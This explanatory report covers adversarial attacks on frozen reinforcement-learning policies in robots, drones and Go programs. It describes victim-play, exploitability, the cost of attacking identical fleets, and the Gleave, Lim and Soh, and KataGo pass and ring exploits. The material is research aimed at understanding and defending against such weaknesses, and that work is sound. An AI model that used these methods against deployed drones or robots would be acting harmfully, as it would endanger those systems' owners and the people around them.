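# Security of fixed reinforcement-learning policies in robots and drones against adversarial interaction

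## How learned controllers are trained, frozen and deployed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to make controllers for walking robots, racing drones and, mostly in simulation so far, teams of drones that pursue a moving target together. Training usually ends before deployment. The manufacturer fixes the controller's internal numbers before installing it, so it no longer learns while operating. Researchers call such a controller frozen, or fixed.

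Freezing a robot's policy prevents an attacker from teaching it harmful behavior in the field, but it also gives the attacker a fixed opponent to watch, practice against and train another machine to defeat. Most experiments on this problem have been done in simulators, and few on physical machines.

### Learning by trial and error

A learned controller works in a loop that repeats every fraction of a second. At each step, it receives an observation, such as a drone's estimated position, speed and tilt, and returns an action, such as a speed for each of four motors. During training, the designer adds a reward, a number that scores each step, such as a small positive score for every moment in the air and a large penalty for a crash.

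The function that turns observations into actions is the policy. In current systems it is a neural network, a long series of additions and multiplications whose constants, called parameters or weights, determine the output. With θ for the weights, o for the observation and a for the action, the policy is a = π_θ(o). A training algorithm adjusts θ to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over time, with later ones usually counting for less:

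return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

To freeze a policy is to stop changing θ.

A learned policy may handle only part of a machine's control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on real robots, distinguishes policies that command joints or motors directly from policies that issue higher-level commands for other software to carry out. For example, a learned pursuit policy might output only a direction of flight, which a conventional autopilot then follows.

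Nearly all training happens in simulation because, as Tang and colleagues note, trial and error on a physical robot is often slow, unsafe or both. No simulator copies the world exactly, so engineers narrow the gap by measuring how real motors respond and building that into the simulator, and by randomising the simulated robot's properties so that the policy trains on many slightly different bodies. This randomisation prepares a policy for chance variation, but an opponent who deliberately looks for the worst case is a harder test.

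If the task includes an opponent, developers commonly use self-play, in which the policy trains against copies or earlier versions of itself and both sides improve together. In *SUB-PLAY*, a study of attacks on simulated teams, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) attribute exploitable policies to self-play, because a finite amount of it cannot guarantee a strategy without weaknesses.

When several robots learn at once, each one's best behaviour keeps shifting because its teammates are changing too. A common solution is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm uses information from the whole team to guide each robot, and in deployment each robot decides for itself with no extra communication. A single central decision-maker is best in theory, but it needs a reliable radio link and becomes unwieldy as the team grows. Robots that learn independently tend to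 perform poorly in large teams.

An autonomous robot normally sees only part of the situation, a condition known as partial observability. Ma and colleagues attribute this to obstacles, noisy sensors, limited sensing range, and areas closed off by rules or permissions. The attacker's robots also have only a partial view.

### Four degrees of fixity

"Frozen" covers several arrangements, which differ in what an opponent can count on.

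The simplest learned controller is a policy with fixed weights and no memory. Its action depends only on the current observation, so the same observation produces the same action throughout its service, or the same action probabilities if the policy chooses partly at random. Such a policy has to behave in a way that suits every body and wind condition it might meet. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) point out in *RAPTOR* that this makes it conservative, so an agile drone flies as cautiously as a sluggish one would have to.

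A policy with fixed weights can also have a memory. A recurrent network passes a set of numbers h from each step to the next, so its action depends on both h and the current observation. The numbers in h change constantly, while the weights θ stay fixed. Eschmann and colleagues built a recurrent controller for quadrotors, drones with four rotors. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different physical properties and used reinforcement learning to train a separate memoryless "teacher" for each. Then they trained one small recurrent network to imitate all the teachers. This network does not receive the drone's physical properties, so it has to infer them from how the drone responds to its commands. The resulting policy, with 2,084 parameters, flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms and adjusted to each within milliseconds. The researchers also swapped propellers,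 flew it in wind and struck a drone with a tool in flight.

A policy with frozen weights can therefore still change its behaviour. An attacker who repeats a manoeuvre against a policy with memory may get a different response because the preceding events were different. The rule that maps recent history to action stays the same, however, so an opponent that practises over whole encounters can in principle learn it. The opponent might even use its opening moves to fill the memory with misleading information. Some walking robots get a similar effect by giving the policy a longer history of observations, while other designs add a separate module that estimates the robot's circumstances and passes the estimate to the main policy.

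A manufacturer may instead replace the weights at intervals. The policy stays frozen between updates, which Ma and colleagues suggest might be months or even years apart. They also point out that every customer of one manufacturer may be running the same policy, so an attack that beats one unit would beat them all until the next update.

Controllers at the far end change their weights during operation, which is called online learning. The robot, or a computer linked to it, keeps applying a training rule to new experience. A version that needs less computation keeps several finished policies and adjusts only how much each one influences the robot's actions, based on recent results. In practice, weight changes last longer than memory, because designers can easily clear a memory at the start of each flight, whereas a weight change remains until further training or a reset undoes it.

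### Why deployers freeze

The simplest reason to fix a policy before deployment is that learning requires exploration, which means trying actions whose results the system does not yet know. After a crash in a simulator, training can restart, but exploration on a real machine can break the robot or bring down the drone. Ma and colleagues give this as the reason physical products normally ship with fixed policies. In RAPTOR, each teacher trained for a million simulated steps and needed roughly the first 100,000 to acquire its main flying skills. Few owners would let a real drone fail repeatedly during that much practice. Researchers who train on physical robots need a way to restart after each failure, which is one reason Tang and colleagues count getting up after a fall among a legged robot's essential skills.

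Computing power also limits learning on board, at least on small machines. Eschmann and colleagues compared their controller with an earlier adaptive policy of 114,872 parameters, which none of their ten drones could run without a stronger computer. Learning on board would take more computation than running a finished policy, because the drone would also have to store experience and repeatedly recompute the weights. Each RAPTOR teacher took 31 minutes to train on one core of a laptop processor. Fighter aircraft and large ground robots have room for more hardware, so this limit matters less for them. Small drones could send their experience to a computer on the ground, but that needs a radio link, which can be jammed.

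A test result applies only to the weights that were tested. If the weights change afterwards, nobody can say how far the result still holds without testing again, which is also a difficulty for certification rules. If each machine in a fleet kept learning alone, their policies would also diverge, so a fault found in one machine might be missing in another. In a team, this divergence could cause harm directly, because each member learned to act alongside teammates that behaved in a particular way.

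Deployers freeze policies mostly for safety, cost and accountability. Protection against tampering is a by-product, and a deployer who freezes a policy to prevent crashes may never have considered how a patient opponent could exploit it.

### Four routes of attack

Attackers can get at a learned controller through its training, its sensors, its software or the world it shares with them.

Poisoning, an attack on training, corrupts the experience or rewards from which the system learns. It can happen before deployment, for instance through a tampered simulator, or during deployment if the robot is still learning. An attack on sensors feeds the robot false readings, for example by faking a satellite-navigation signal or shining a laser into a camera. In an attack on software, the attacker breaks into the computer to copy, alter or replace the policy.

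Adversarial interaction is the remaining route of attack and the subject of this report. The attacker acts only in the shared environment, by moving their own robots, vehicles or bodies, and has no access to the victim's software or sensors. An evading drone that slips behind a building changes what its pursuers see, but their sensors still report the scene correctly. The pursuers fail because their policy responds badly to accurate observations. In the threat model of Ma and colleagues, the attacker fully controls one team, can retrain it at will and can play against the victim team. The attacker knows how many members the victim team has, sees only part of the environment and may not alter it. The victim's policy is a black box, so the attacker can observe its behaviour but not its parameters. The most demanding condition is being able to play against the victim many times, which is realistic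 if the victim is a product on open sale, but much less so if it is a military system that the attacker meets only in combat.

Freezing blocks only one of these attacks, poisoning through experience gathered in the field, because the robot does not update its weights from that experience. If the manufacturer trains the next version on collected flight records, attackers can still poison the policy, but the effect is delayed until that version is deployed. Any poisoning from before the freeze stays in the policy until the next update. Sensor attacks and intrusions still work, although fixed weights are easier to check for tampering because any difference from the approved copy is suspect. Attacks through interaction are the only ones that freezing may make easier.

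An attack that relies only on manoeuvring against a drone may be the hardest kind to notice. An intruder may leave traces in a computer, and a fake navigation signal can be recorded, but when a well-chosen manoeuvre makes a drone lose its target, the record shows only that the target was lost. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study of attacks on military AI in general, found that the difficulty of telling a deliberate attack from an ordinary malfunction can lead to miscalculation and mistrust between states.

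### Learned control in the field

Learned control is most mature in legged robots. Tang and colleagues grade work from level 0, tested only in simulation, to level 5, used in commercial products. They report that ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics have all built reinforcement learning into the control of their four-legged robots, for work such as industrial inspection, delivery and rescue. These robots have mainly learned to walk. They do not normally face adversaries, though they could in some jobs.

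AI agents that fly combat aircraft are in flight trials. DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced in July that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in tests, with a human supervising. In earlier flights in the same line of work, an agent flew an experimental jet, the X-62A, in a dogfight. AI agents trained in simulation have also flown the Swedish Gripen E in trials of combat beyond visual range, according to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*.

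Drone swarms are in combat use, but much of the public information about them describes something simpler than a learned team policy. The simplest swarms only avoid all attacking the same target, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. Russia's V2U drones have wings of different colours that set their order of attack, and a drone takes over a target if it sees the one before it miss. A drone that loses sight of its predecessor may attack out of turn and lead those behind it to do the same, so a fixed rule written by hand, like a learned policy, can have a weakness that an opponent could learn to trigger.

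The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reported that units in Ukraine had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times by 2025, with three to eight drones at a time. Its experts doubted that swarms could yet adapt to a changing battlefield by themselves. In blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, says that people still choose the targets, and the head of Ukraine's military AI centre says that swarms are in the test phase and that there is much he cannot reveal. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) has reported eight weeks of army experiments with an eight-drone swarm and plans more for 2026 and 2027.

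Russian claims go further. *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses*, from the state news agency TASS, cites a defence ministry journal's claim that Russian swarms moved from tests to operational use in 2025 and 2026. The journal is describing its own side's weapons, and the word "swarm" is used loosely. *Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, objects that people routinely call any large attack with Shahed drones a swarm.

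China's work is visible mainly through patents, tenders and papers. *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published in Hindustan Times, describes a simulation at Beihang University in which five defending drones, modelled on hawks, destroyed five attackers, modelled on doves, in 5.3 seconds. Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the Journal that the hard part is getting such algorithms to work on real drones, because they cannot perceive one another well enough and so depend on radio. The investigation describes military use of self-teaching AI worldwide as in its infancy and "shrouded in secrecy".

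Armed forces and their suppliers publish numbers of drones, kinds of mission and the role of the operator, but they seldom disclose whether reinforcement learning produced the behaviour, and even more rarely whether any weights change in flight. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that militaries increasingly consider real-time battlefield learning for drones as a way to keep up with new threats. For now, anyone assessing the vulnerability of a particular fielded swarm has to reason from published research systems, whose policies outsiders can inspect and attack.

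## Why a fixed policy can be learned and beaten

An attacker can practise against any frozen controller with the same trial-and-error methods that produced it. How much the attacker gains depends on how far the policy is from ideal play, and in some contests an ideal policy can stay frozen for years without giving the attacker an advantage.

### Folding the victim into the environment

Researchers model a contest between two robots as a stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. At each step the game is in a state s, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of both robots. The adversary chooses an action a while the victim chooses an action b. The game then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b), and the adversary receives a reward R(s, a, b). In a zero-sum game, the victim receives −R(s, a, b).

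A victim that is still learning is a moving target, a problem that Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, count among the two main difficulties of training several agents at once. Freezing the victim removes it for the adversary. Let π(b | s) be the probability that the frozen victim takes action b in state s. Since these probabilities stay the same, they can be averaged into the rules of the game:

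T_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

R_π(s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · R(s, a, b)

Each sum runs over all the victim's possible actions, so b no longer appears on the left. The result is a Markov decision process, a problem with one decision-maker and fixed odds for what follows each of its actions. This is the standard problem that reinforcement-learning algorithms solve. If a guard drone turns left at a certain junction 70% of the time, an evader that goes left meets it with probability 0.7, so the evader can treat the guard as part of the environment, like a gate that is shut 70% of the time.

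Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used this reduction to attack simulated robots. They point out that the attacker cannot compute the sums because it does not know π, so it has to learn from experience. Every encounter with the victim provides samples from T_π and R_π, which are all a reinforcement-learning algorithm needs. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove that if the victim's action depends only on the current state, then one of the best possible replies also depends only on the current state and involves no randomness, which simplifies the attacker's search.

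For teams, Ma and colleagues prove a version of the same result. They take a whole course of events τ, from the first step to the last, and split its probability into two factors:

P(τ) = C(τ) · Π_t π_A(a_t | o_t)

The first factor, C(τ), covers the starting position, the physics, the behaviour of the sensors and the frozen victim team's choices. The second is the product, over all steps t, of the probability that the adversary team chooses a_t given its observation o_t. Only the second factor changes as the adversary trains. The adversary's problem is still harder than an ordinary Markov decision process, since its robots must coordinate and each may see only part of the scene.

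### Victims with memory and victims that change

The reduction also applies to a victim with memory. If the victim's action depends on the current state and the last K steps, the attacker can treat all of that as one larger state, and the victim again becomes a fixed part of the environment. Zhu and Lin prove that the attacker then needs to remember only K steps. However, the problem grows quickly with K. In a game with 100 states and 10 combinations of moves, each remembered step can take 1,000 forms, so three steps of memory multiply the number of states by up to a billion. A neural network can make this more manageable by generalising across similar histories.

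Recurrent controllers such as RAPTOR fit the same scheme, with their internal numbers h replacing the list of past steps. The attacker cannot read h but can estimate it from its own record of the encounter. A victim that draws its policy at random from a pool before each encounter is harder to attack, because the attacker does not know which policy it is facing. Zhu and Lin show that the attacker's best reply may then need more than any fixed length of memory, and that computing it is hard.

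A victim that changes its policy between encounters can prevent the attacker from learning to beat it. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies a learner whose opponent may react to the learner's earlier policies. Here the learner is the attacker and the opponent is the victim. If the victim neither reacts nor changes, the attacker has the ordinary problem described above. If the victim can remember the attacker's past policies without limit, then in some games no attacker ever closes the gap to the best result it could have had. Even a victim that ignores the attacker but switches among a small set of policies in an arbitrary order can force the attacker to play a number of encounters that grows exponentially with the length of the game.

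These are worst cases constructed for the proofs. Nguyen-Tang and Arora also give algorithms that succeed against a changing victim if its memory is bounded, its way of reacting stays the same, and it reacts similarly to similar strategies. A robot that updates its weights by a regular rule may nearly meet those conditions, so learning in the field does not by itself make a robot unpredictable.

### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

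The reduction says that an attacker can learn to play well against a frozen policy, but not how well that will turn out. Write V(π, μ) for the adversary's expected return when the victim plays π and the adversary plays μ. A best response to π is any μ that makes V(π, μ) as large as possible. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies (π*, μ*) from which neither side gains by changing its own policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game this means that, for every other π and μ,

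V(π*, μ) ≤ V(π*, μ*) ≤ V(π, μ*)

The middle term is the value of the game, v*. The left half of the line matters most for fixed policies. If the victim always plays π*, no adversary gets more than v* on average, however long it trains or however closely it studies the victim. *PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this argument to justify training robust policies by searching for an equilibrium.

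Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this standard:

exploitability(π) = max_μ V(π, μ) − v*

A policy's exploitability is zero if it is an equilibrium policy and positive if a well-chosen opponent can push its expected payoff below the value of the game. Studies of game-playing programs usually report the average exploitability over both players' positions. A policy can be exploitable whether or not it is frozen, but freezing it leaves the weakness in place, which gives an adversary time to find it.

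The guarantee is only that the victim will get at least the value of the game, which may be poor. If the evader is faster than its pursuers, even perfect pursuit will usually fail. Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction when they divide the most an attacker can achieve into a part due to the victim's policy and a part due to the contest itself. The guarantee also covers only the game that the designers modelled. If they trained the pursuers against evaders that fly at up to 15 metres per second, it does not apply against one that flies at 20.

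According to *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), policies trained in games that reward cooperation are easier to exploit than those trained in zero-sum games, because they may have learned to cooperate in ways that an opponent can abuse. Gleave and colleagues likewise note that in driving, which is not zero-sum, even the optimal policy may be exploitable. A delivery robot should give way to anyone who steps in front of it, but this also lets anyone stop it.

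### A guard and three exits

The definitions are easiest to see in a one-step game. An evader leaves a building by one of three exits, A, B or C, while a guard drone covers one of them. The guard catches the evader only if both choose the same exit. The evader scores 1 if it escapes and 0 if it is caught.

The game has only one state, so the reduction leaves the evader with three numbers to learn, the chance of escaping by each exit. Each equals 1 minus the chance that the guard covers that exit. The three covering chances add up to 1, so at least one is a third or less, and an evader that knows them can escape at least two-thirds of the time. A guard that picks each exit with equal probability holds every evader to exactly two-thirds, which is the value of the game.

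| Guard's chances of covering A, B, C | Evader's best exit | Chance of escape | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | any | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | C | 0.680 | 0.013 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | C | 0.800 | 0.133 |
| 1, 0, 0 | B or C | 1.000 | 0.333 |

All four guards have fixed policies. The first can keep its policy indefinitely, even if the evader knows it in full, because the evader still can't tell which exit the guard will randomly pick on a given night. But if the evader can work out the guard's random numbers in advance, the first guard is no better than the last.

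A guard that randomises equally catches only a third of evaders even if most of them use exit A, while a guard that favours A catches more. A guard trained against those evaders therefore gets more reward by favouring A, which makes it exploitable.

### Why self-play can stop short of equilibrium

Self-play has a related difficulty, because each side trains against whatever the other is doing at the time. Suppose the guard starts by covering exits A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The evader learns to leave by C, so the guard learns to cover C, and then the evader moves to A or B. Each side keeps improving against its current opponent, but neither necessarily gets closer to choosing at random. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) reports the same oscillation in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins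 match.

Self-play relies on the assumption that if a new version of a policy beats the last one, it should beat the earlier ones too, which *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) calls transitivity. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors and in many games where players move simultaneously or lack full information. Both conditions usually hold when robots compete. A policy frozen after such training keeps whatever behavior it had when training stopped.

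A policy's training record may not show that it is exploitable. Guo and colleagues describe self-play as ending when both sides win about half their games, but two copies of a badly exploitable policy also each win about half their games against each other.

Games like chess, in which players take turns and see the whole board, are more favourable to self-play. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games of this kind. If each new policy is simply a best response to the last one, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) adds the condition that the response must be optimal in every position, including those the current opponent never allows to arise. Otherwise, the sequence of policies may never settle. A neural network is unlikely to play perfectly in positions it has seldom seen.

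Self-play can also do much better than its reputation suggests. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs on five games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. General-purpose self-play methods, tuned with a larger reward than usual for keeping choices random, were the strongest overall, matching or beating algorithms designed specifically to find equilibria. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that self-play with a suitable penalty on extreme choices converges to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

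Rudolph and colleagues warn against generalising from five games, four of them much alike. Nobody can compute the exploitability of a robot policy that controls continuous motion, so a developer also cannot check directly how close self-play came to an unexploitable policy. Developers usually do what an attacker would do instead, which is to hold the policy fixed, train an opponent against it and measure how much the opponent wins. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) notes that this gives only a lower limit on exploitability. The trained opponent may not be the best one possible, so a developer who finds no weakness has only weak evidence that there is none.

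Matches against strong opponents are also a poor guide to how badly a fixed policy can be beaten. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained an agent to play Leduc, a simplified form of poker. A near-equilibrium program won 0.72 points a game from it, while an opponent trained specifically against it won about 2.2, averaged over the two seats.

Timbers and colleagues also point out that exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses only to one obscure line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. The researchers suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness. Obscurity is a reasonable defence if the policy changes before anyone finds the weakness, but a much poorer one if the policy is fixed and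 stays in service for years.

### Which equilibria are hard to compute

If equilibrium play is safe, a developer might try to calculate it. Whether that is feasible depends on who is playing, and discussions of adversarial policies sometimes overlook this. Ma and colleagues write that finding an equilibrium in a multi-agent competition is at least as hard as solving PPAD-complete problems, and conclude that deployed multi-agent policies are exploitable. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in a class called PPAD, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve them. But equilibria are much easier to find in some competitions. In June 2026, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues completed the analysis for teams in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*.

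| Contest | Example | Finding a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| One against one, zero-sum | A guard and an evader | Efficient: time grows polynomially with the size of the game |
| Two or more independent teammates against one, zero-sum | Pursuers surrounding one evader | CLS-complete |
| Two or more against two or more, zero-sum | Swarm against swarm | PPAD-complete, even at moderate precision |
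| Two players whose interests partly overlap | Two cars at a junction | PPAD-complete |

CLS is a smaller class inside PPAD, and its hardest problems also have no known efficient solution. Ma and colleagues' statement is therefore right for swarm against swarm, though the proof for zero-sum teams came two years after they wrote. It is wrong for one robot against another, where the obstacle is the size of the game. Two-player no-limit poker has around 10^160 decision points by Timbers and colleagues' count, and two robots moving through continuous space can be in infinitely many situations.

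Hardness also does not show that any particular trained policy is exploitable. The results concern the worst case and depend on the precision required. According to *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024), CLS-hardness means that we should not expect a method whose running time grows only with the number of digits of accuracy. The new result for teams is stronger, but Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether a rough equilibrium is easy to find when the margin of error is a fixed constant. A rough equilibrium would be enough for a deployer, since few attackers would spend months training to escape one more time in a hundred.

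An equilibrium also protects a team less than it protects a single robot. It guarantees only that no player can gain by changing its policy alone. That is enough against a lone evader, because no other opponent could change. But an attacker who controls a whole team can retrain all its members together, and may gain against a frozen team by doing so.

### What identical copies give away

An attacker needs many encounters to find the weakness of a guard that covers exits A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the attacker can see which exit the guard covers each time, the estimated difference between the probabilities for B and C has a standard error (typical sampling error) of about 0.7/√n after n encounters. The true difference is 0.1, which equals two standard errors when n is about 200. With that many encounters, the observed counts put B and C in the right order about 98%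 of the time. An attacker who learns only whether the guard caught the evader needs about 150 attempts at each of these two exits, or 300 in total.

The evader can get part of the gain sooner. About 76 observations are enough to tell A from B by the same standard, and an evader that avoids A and picks between B and C at random escapes 75% of the time. A guard closer to equilibrium is harder to learn. Telling a probability of 0.33 from one of 0.32 takes about 26,000 observations, and the gain is a tenth as large.

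If a guard robot has one encounter a week, collecting 200 observations of it takes nearly four years. At the same rate, a fleet of 100 drones running one frozen policy provides 200 observations in two weeks, and no single owner would see anything unusual in two encounters. An attacker who can buy a unit can run all 200 in private. Recordings of any unit in the fleet are useful too. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes an attack that trains an imitation of the victim from its observed behaviour and uses what it learns to build a better adversary.

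An evader that always uses C gains 0.133 escapes per encounter over what an equilibrium guard would allow. Because the attack works on every copy of the policy, this adds up to about 13 extra escapes a week across the fleet. If the manufacturer updates the policy every six months and the attacker spends the first two weeks watching, the attacker gains about 320 extra escapes before the next update. Owners share this vulnerability even if they bought their drones for different purposes, and none of them can fix it alone if only the manufacturer can change the weights. If each drone had its own pattern of preferences, the attacker would have to study each one separately, and at one encounter a week the update would arrive long before the attacker had seen enough.

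A real pursuit policy has far more than three options, and learning to beat one can take millions of simulated steps, so the figure of 200 does not apply to real drones. Pooling evidence from identical units still helps the attacker, because each unit adds evidence at the same rate.

Pooling results can help the defender too. If evaders used to choose exits at random and escaped two-thirds of the time, an escape rate of 80% is two standard errors above the old rate after about 50 encounters. A hundred drones produce that many encounters in half a week, but the change can be detected that soon only if their owners report to someone who combines the results.

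## Opponents trained against a single frozen robot or game-playing system

In 2019 Gleave and colleagues tried the attack on simulated robots, and most later work starts from their set-up. They attacked policies that Bansal and colleagues had trained and released for two-player contests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Three of the contests use humanoids. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker and across a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty kick in football. In Sumo Humans, a fighter wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen. Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged bodies.

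The victims had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million steps, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze one victim at a time and trained a new opponent against it, a procedure that later researchers call victim-play. The new opponent began with random weights and had no access to the victim's. It received a reward only at the end of each contest, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Its training lasted 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims', and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

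In the game You Shall Not Pass, the adversary stopped the runner in 86% of contests, while the blocker that had trained alongside the runner stopped it in 47%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact between them. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground. In Sumo, a fighter that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The other two victims lost 62% and 45% of their matches, less often than against ordinary opponents.

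### Confusion or better play

The simplest explanation would be that the adversary plays better than the opponents the victim trained with. Gleave and colleagues tested this by preventing the victim, a runner, from seeing its opponent's position. They replaced the inputs that describe that position with fixed values typical of the start of a contest and changed nothing else.

| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
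|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, the ordinary blocker became more dangerous, as a skilled blocker should, but the adversary almost stopped winning. The adversary just lay on the floor, and it had been winning through its effect on what the runner observed.

The researchers also tested the victims against an opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp, to see whether any strange opponent could beat them. Both opponents won less than 1% of contests in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. They won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, so part of the adversary's success in that game may come simply from behaving strangely.

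The researchers then examined the victim network's activations, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute at each step. They fitted a statistical model to activations recorded during play against an ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how probable the activations were during play against other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activations. This fits the idea that legal movements can lead the network into states that training never covered, where its output may be useless.

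Unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation, though. The randomly moving opponent produced activations almost as improbable as the adversary's but hardly ever won. In Sumo Humans, two ordinary opponents produced activations as improbable as the random one's. Most unfamiliar situations seem harmless to the victim, and victim-play probably works by searching them for the few opponent postures that make this particular victim fall.

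The blinding test was needed because a high win rate alone does not show whether an opponent has found a blind spot or simply fights better. *Reinforcement Learning* describes similar experiments with the fighting game Street Fighter, in which new opponents trained against frozen policies until they stopped improving. They won 91% to 96% of matches against policies whose two sides had trained independently, and 94% against policies from a league, a method that trains against a pool of rivals. The frozen policies were therefore far from unbeatable, but these win rates do not show which of the two explanations is correct.

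### A replication and the size of the observation

Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* repeated the experiments and only partly reproduced the results. The team's adversaries won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend, flailing on the ground as the original adversaries had. In Sumo Humans they won 70%, 12% and 36% against the three victims. The 70% is doubtful because the team's table also shows that victim winning 37% of its matches against the same adversary, and the two figures add up to more than 100%.

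The attack failed on all four ant victims, which won 60% to 69% of matches against the adversaries trained to beat them but only 34% to 44% against ordinary opponents. The blinding test worked in one of the four games, You Shall Not Pass, where the blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. In the other games, blinded victims did badly against nearly every opponent. Safe RL Team attributes this to holding constant the inputs that give the opponent's position relative to the victim, which makes the opponent appear to move whenever the victim does. Gleave and colleagues had corrected for the victim's own movement, but the team considered that correction implausible for an attacker who treats the victim as a black box.

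Gleave and colleagues had much less success against the ants than against the humanoids. They hypothesized that the more of a policy's input an opponent controls, the more easily it can find inputs that make the policy fail. An opponent accounts for 15 of the numbers an ant observes and 24 of those a humanoid observes. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple than a two-legged one, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

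Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested robots that receive a much smaller observation. Their simulated robot has to load two boxes into a cart while a simulated human walks about on the other side of a road that neither can cross. The robot observes 12 numbers, all accurate, and only two of them give the human's position, which is irrelevant to the task. Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human that moved at random, then froze them and trained three adversarial humans against each one. Robots that had scored near the maximum of 6 did much worse against at least one of their adversaries, and in the worst case the average score fell by 126%, to below zero. Typically the human stayed near a corner of the map and the robot stopped moving until time ran out.

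The attack therefore does not require a large observation. The robots had lacked variety in their training. A human that takes each step in a random direction rarely gets far, so the robots had seldom met one in a corner. When Lim and Soh trained new robots with a human that kept walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time, and so covered more of the map, the adversaries had no visible effect. Covering everything another body could do with its joints is harder than covering a two-dimensional position, and Lim and Soh doubt that such coverage is feasible in more complex settings.

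### Superhuman Go programs

The humanoid victims were clumsy, and a much stronger policy might have no such gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning. It can also search ahead before it plays, and its developers measure this search in "visits" per move.

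The attackers had more access than in the humanoid experiments. They could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but could not read its weights. The adversary used the network to predict KataGo's replies when it searched ahead. It started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

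The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was still behind under the scoring rules it was using. In Go, two passes in a row end the game. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. A hard-coded rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

The researchers repeated the attack on the repaired version of KataGo and got a different adversary. In Go, a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, or 14% of the total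 for KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on expensive consumer hardware. More search makes KataGo less vulnerable to the attack, but no practical amount made it safe. KataGo's developers later trained the program on ring positions, which made the attack less effective but did not stop it.

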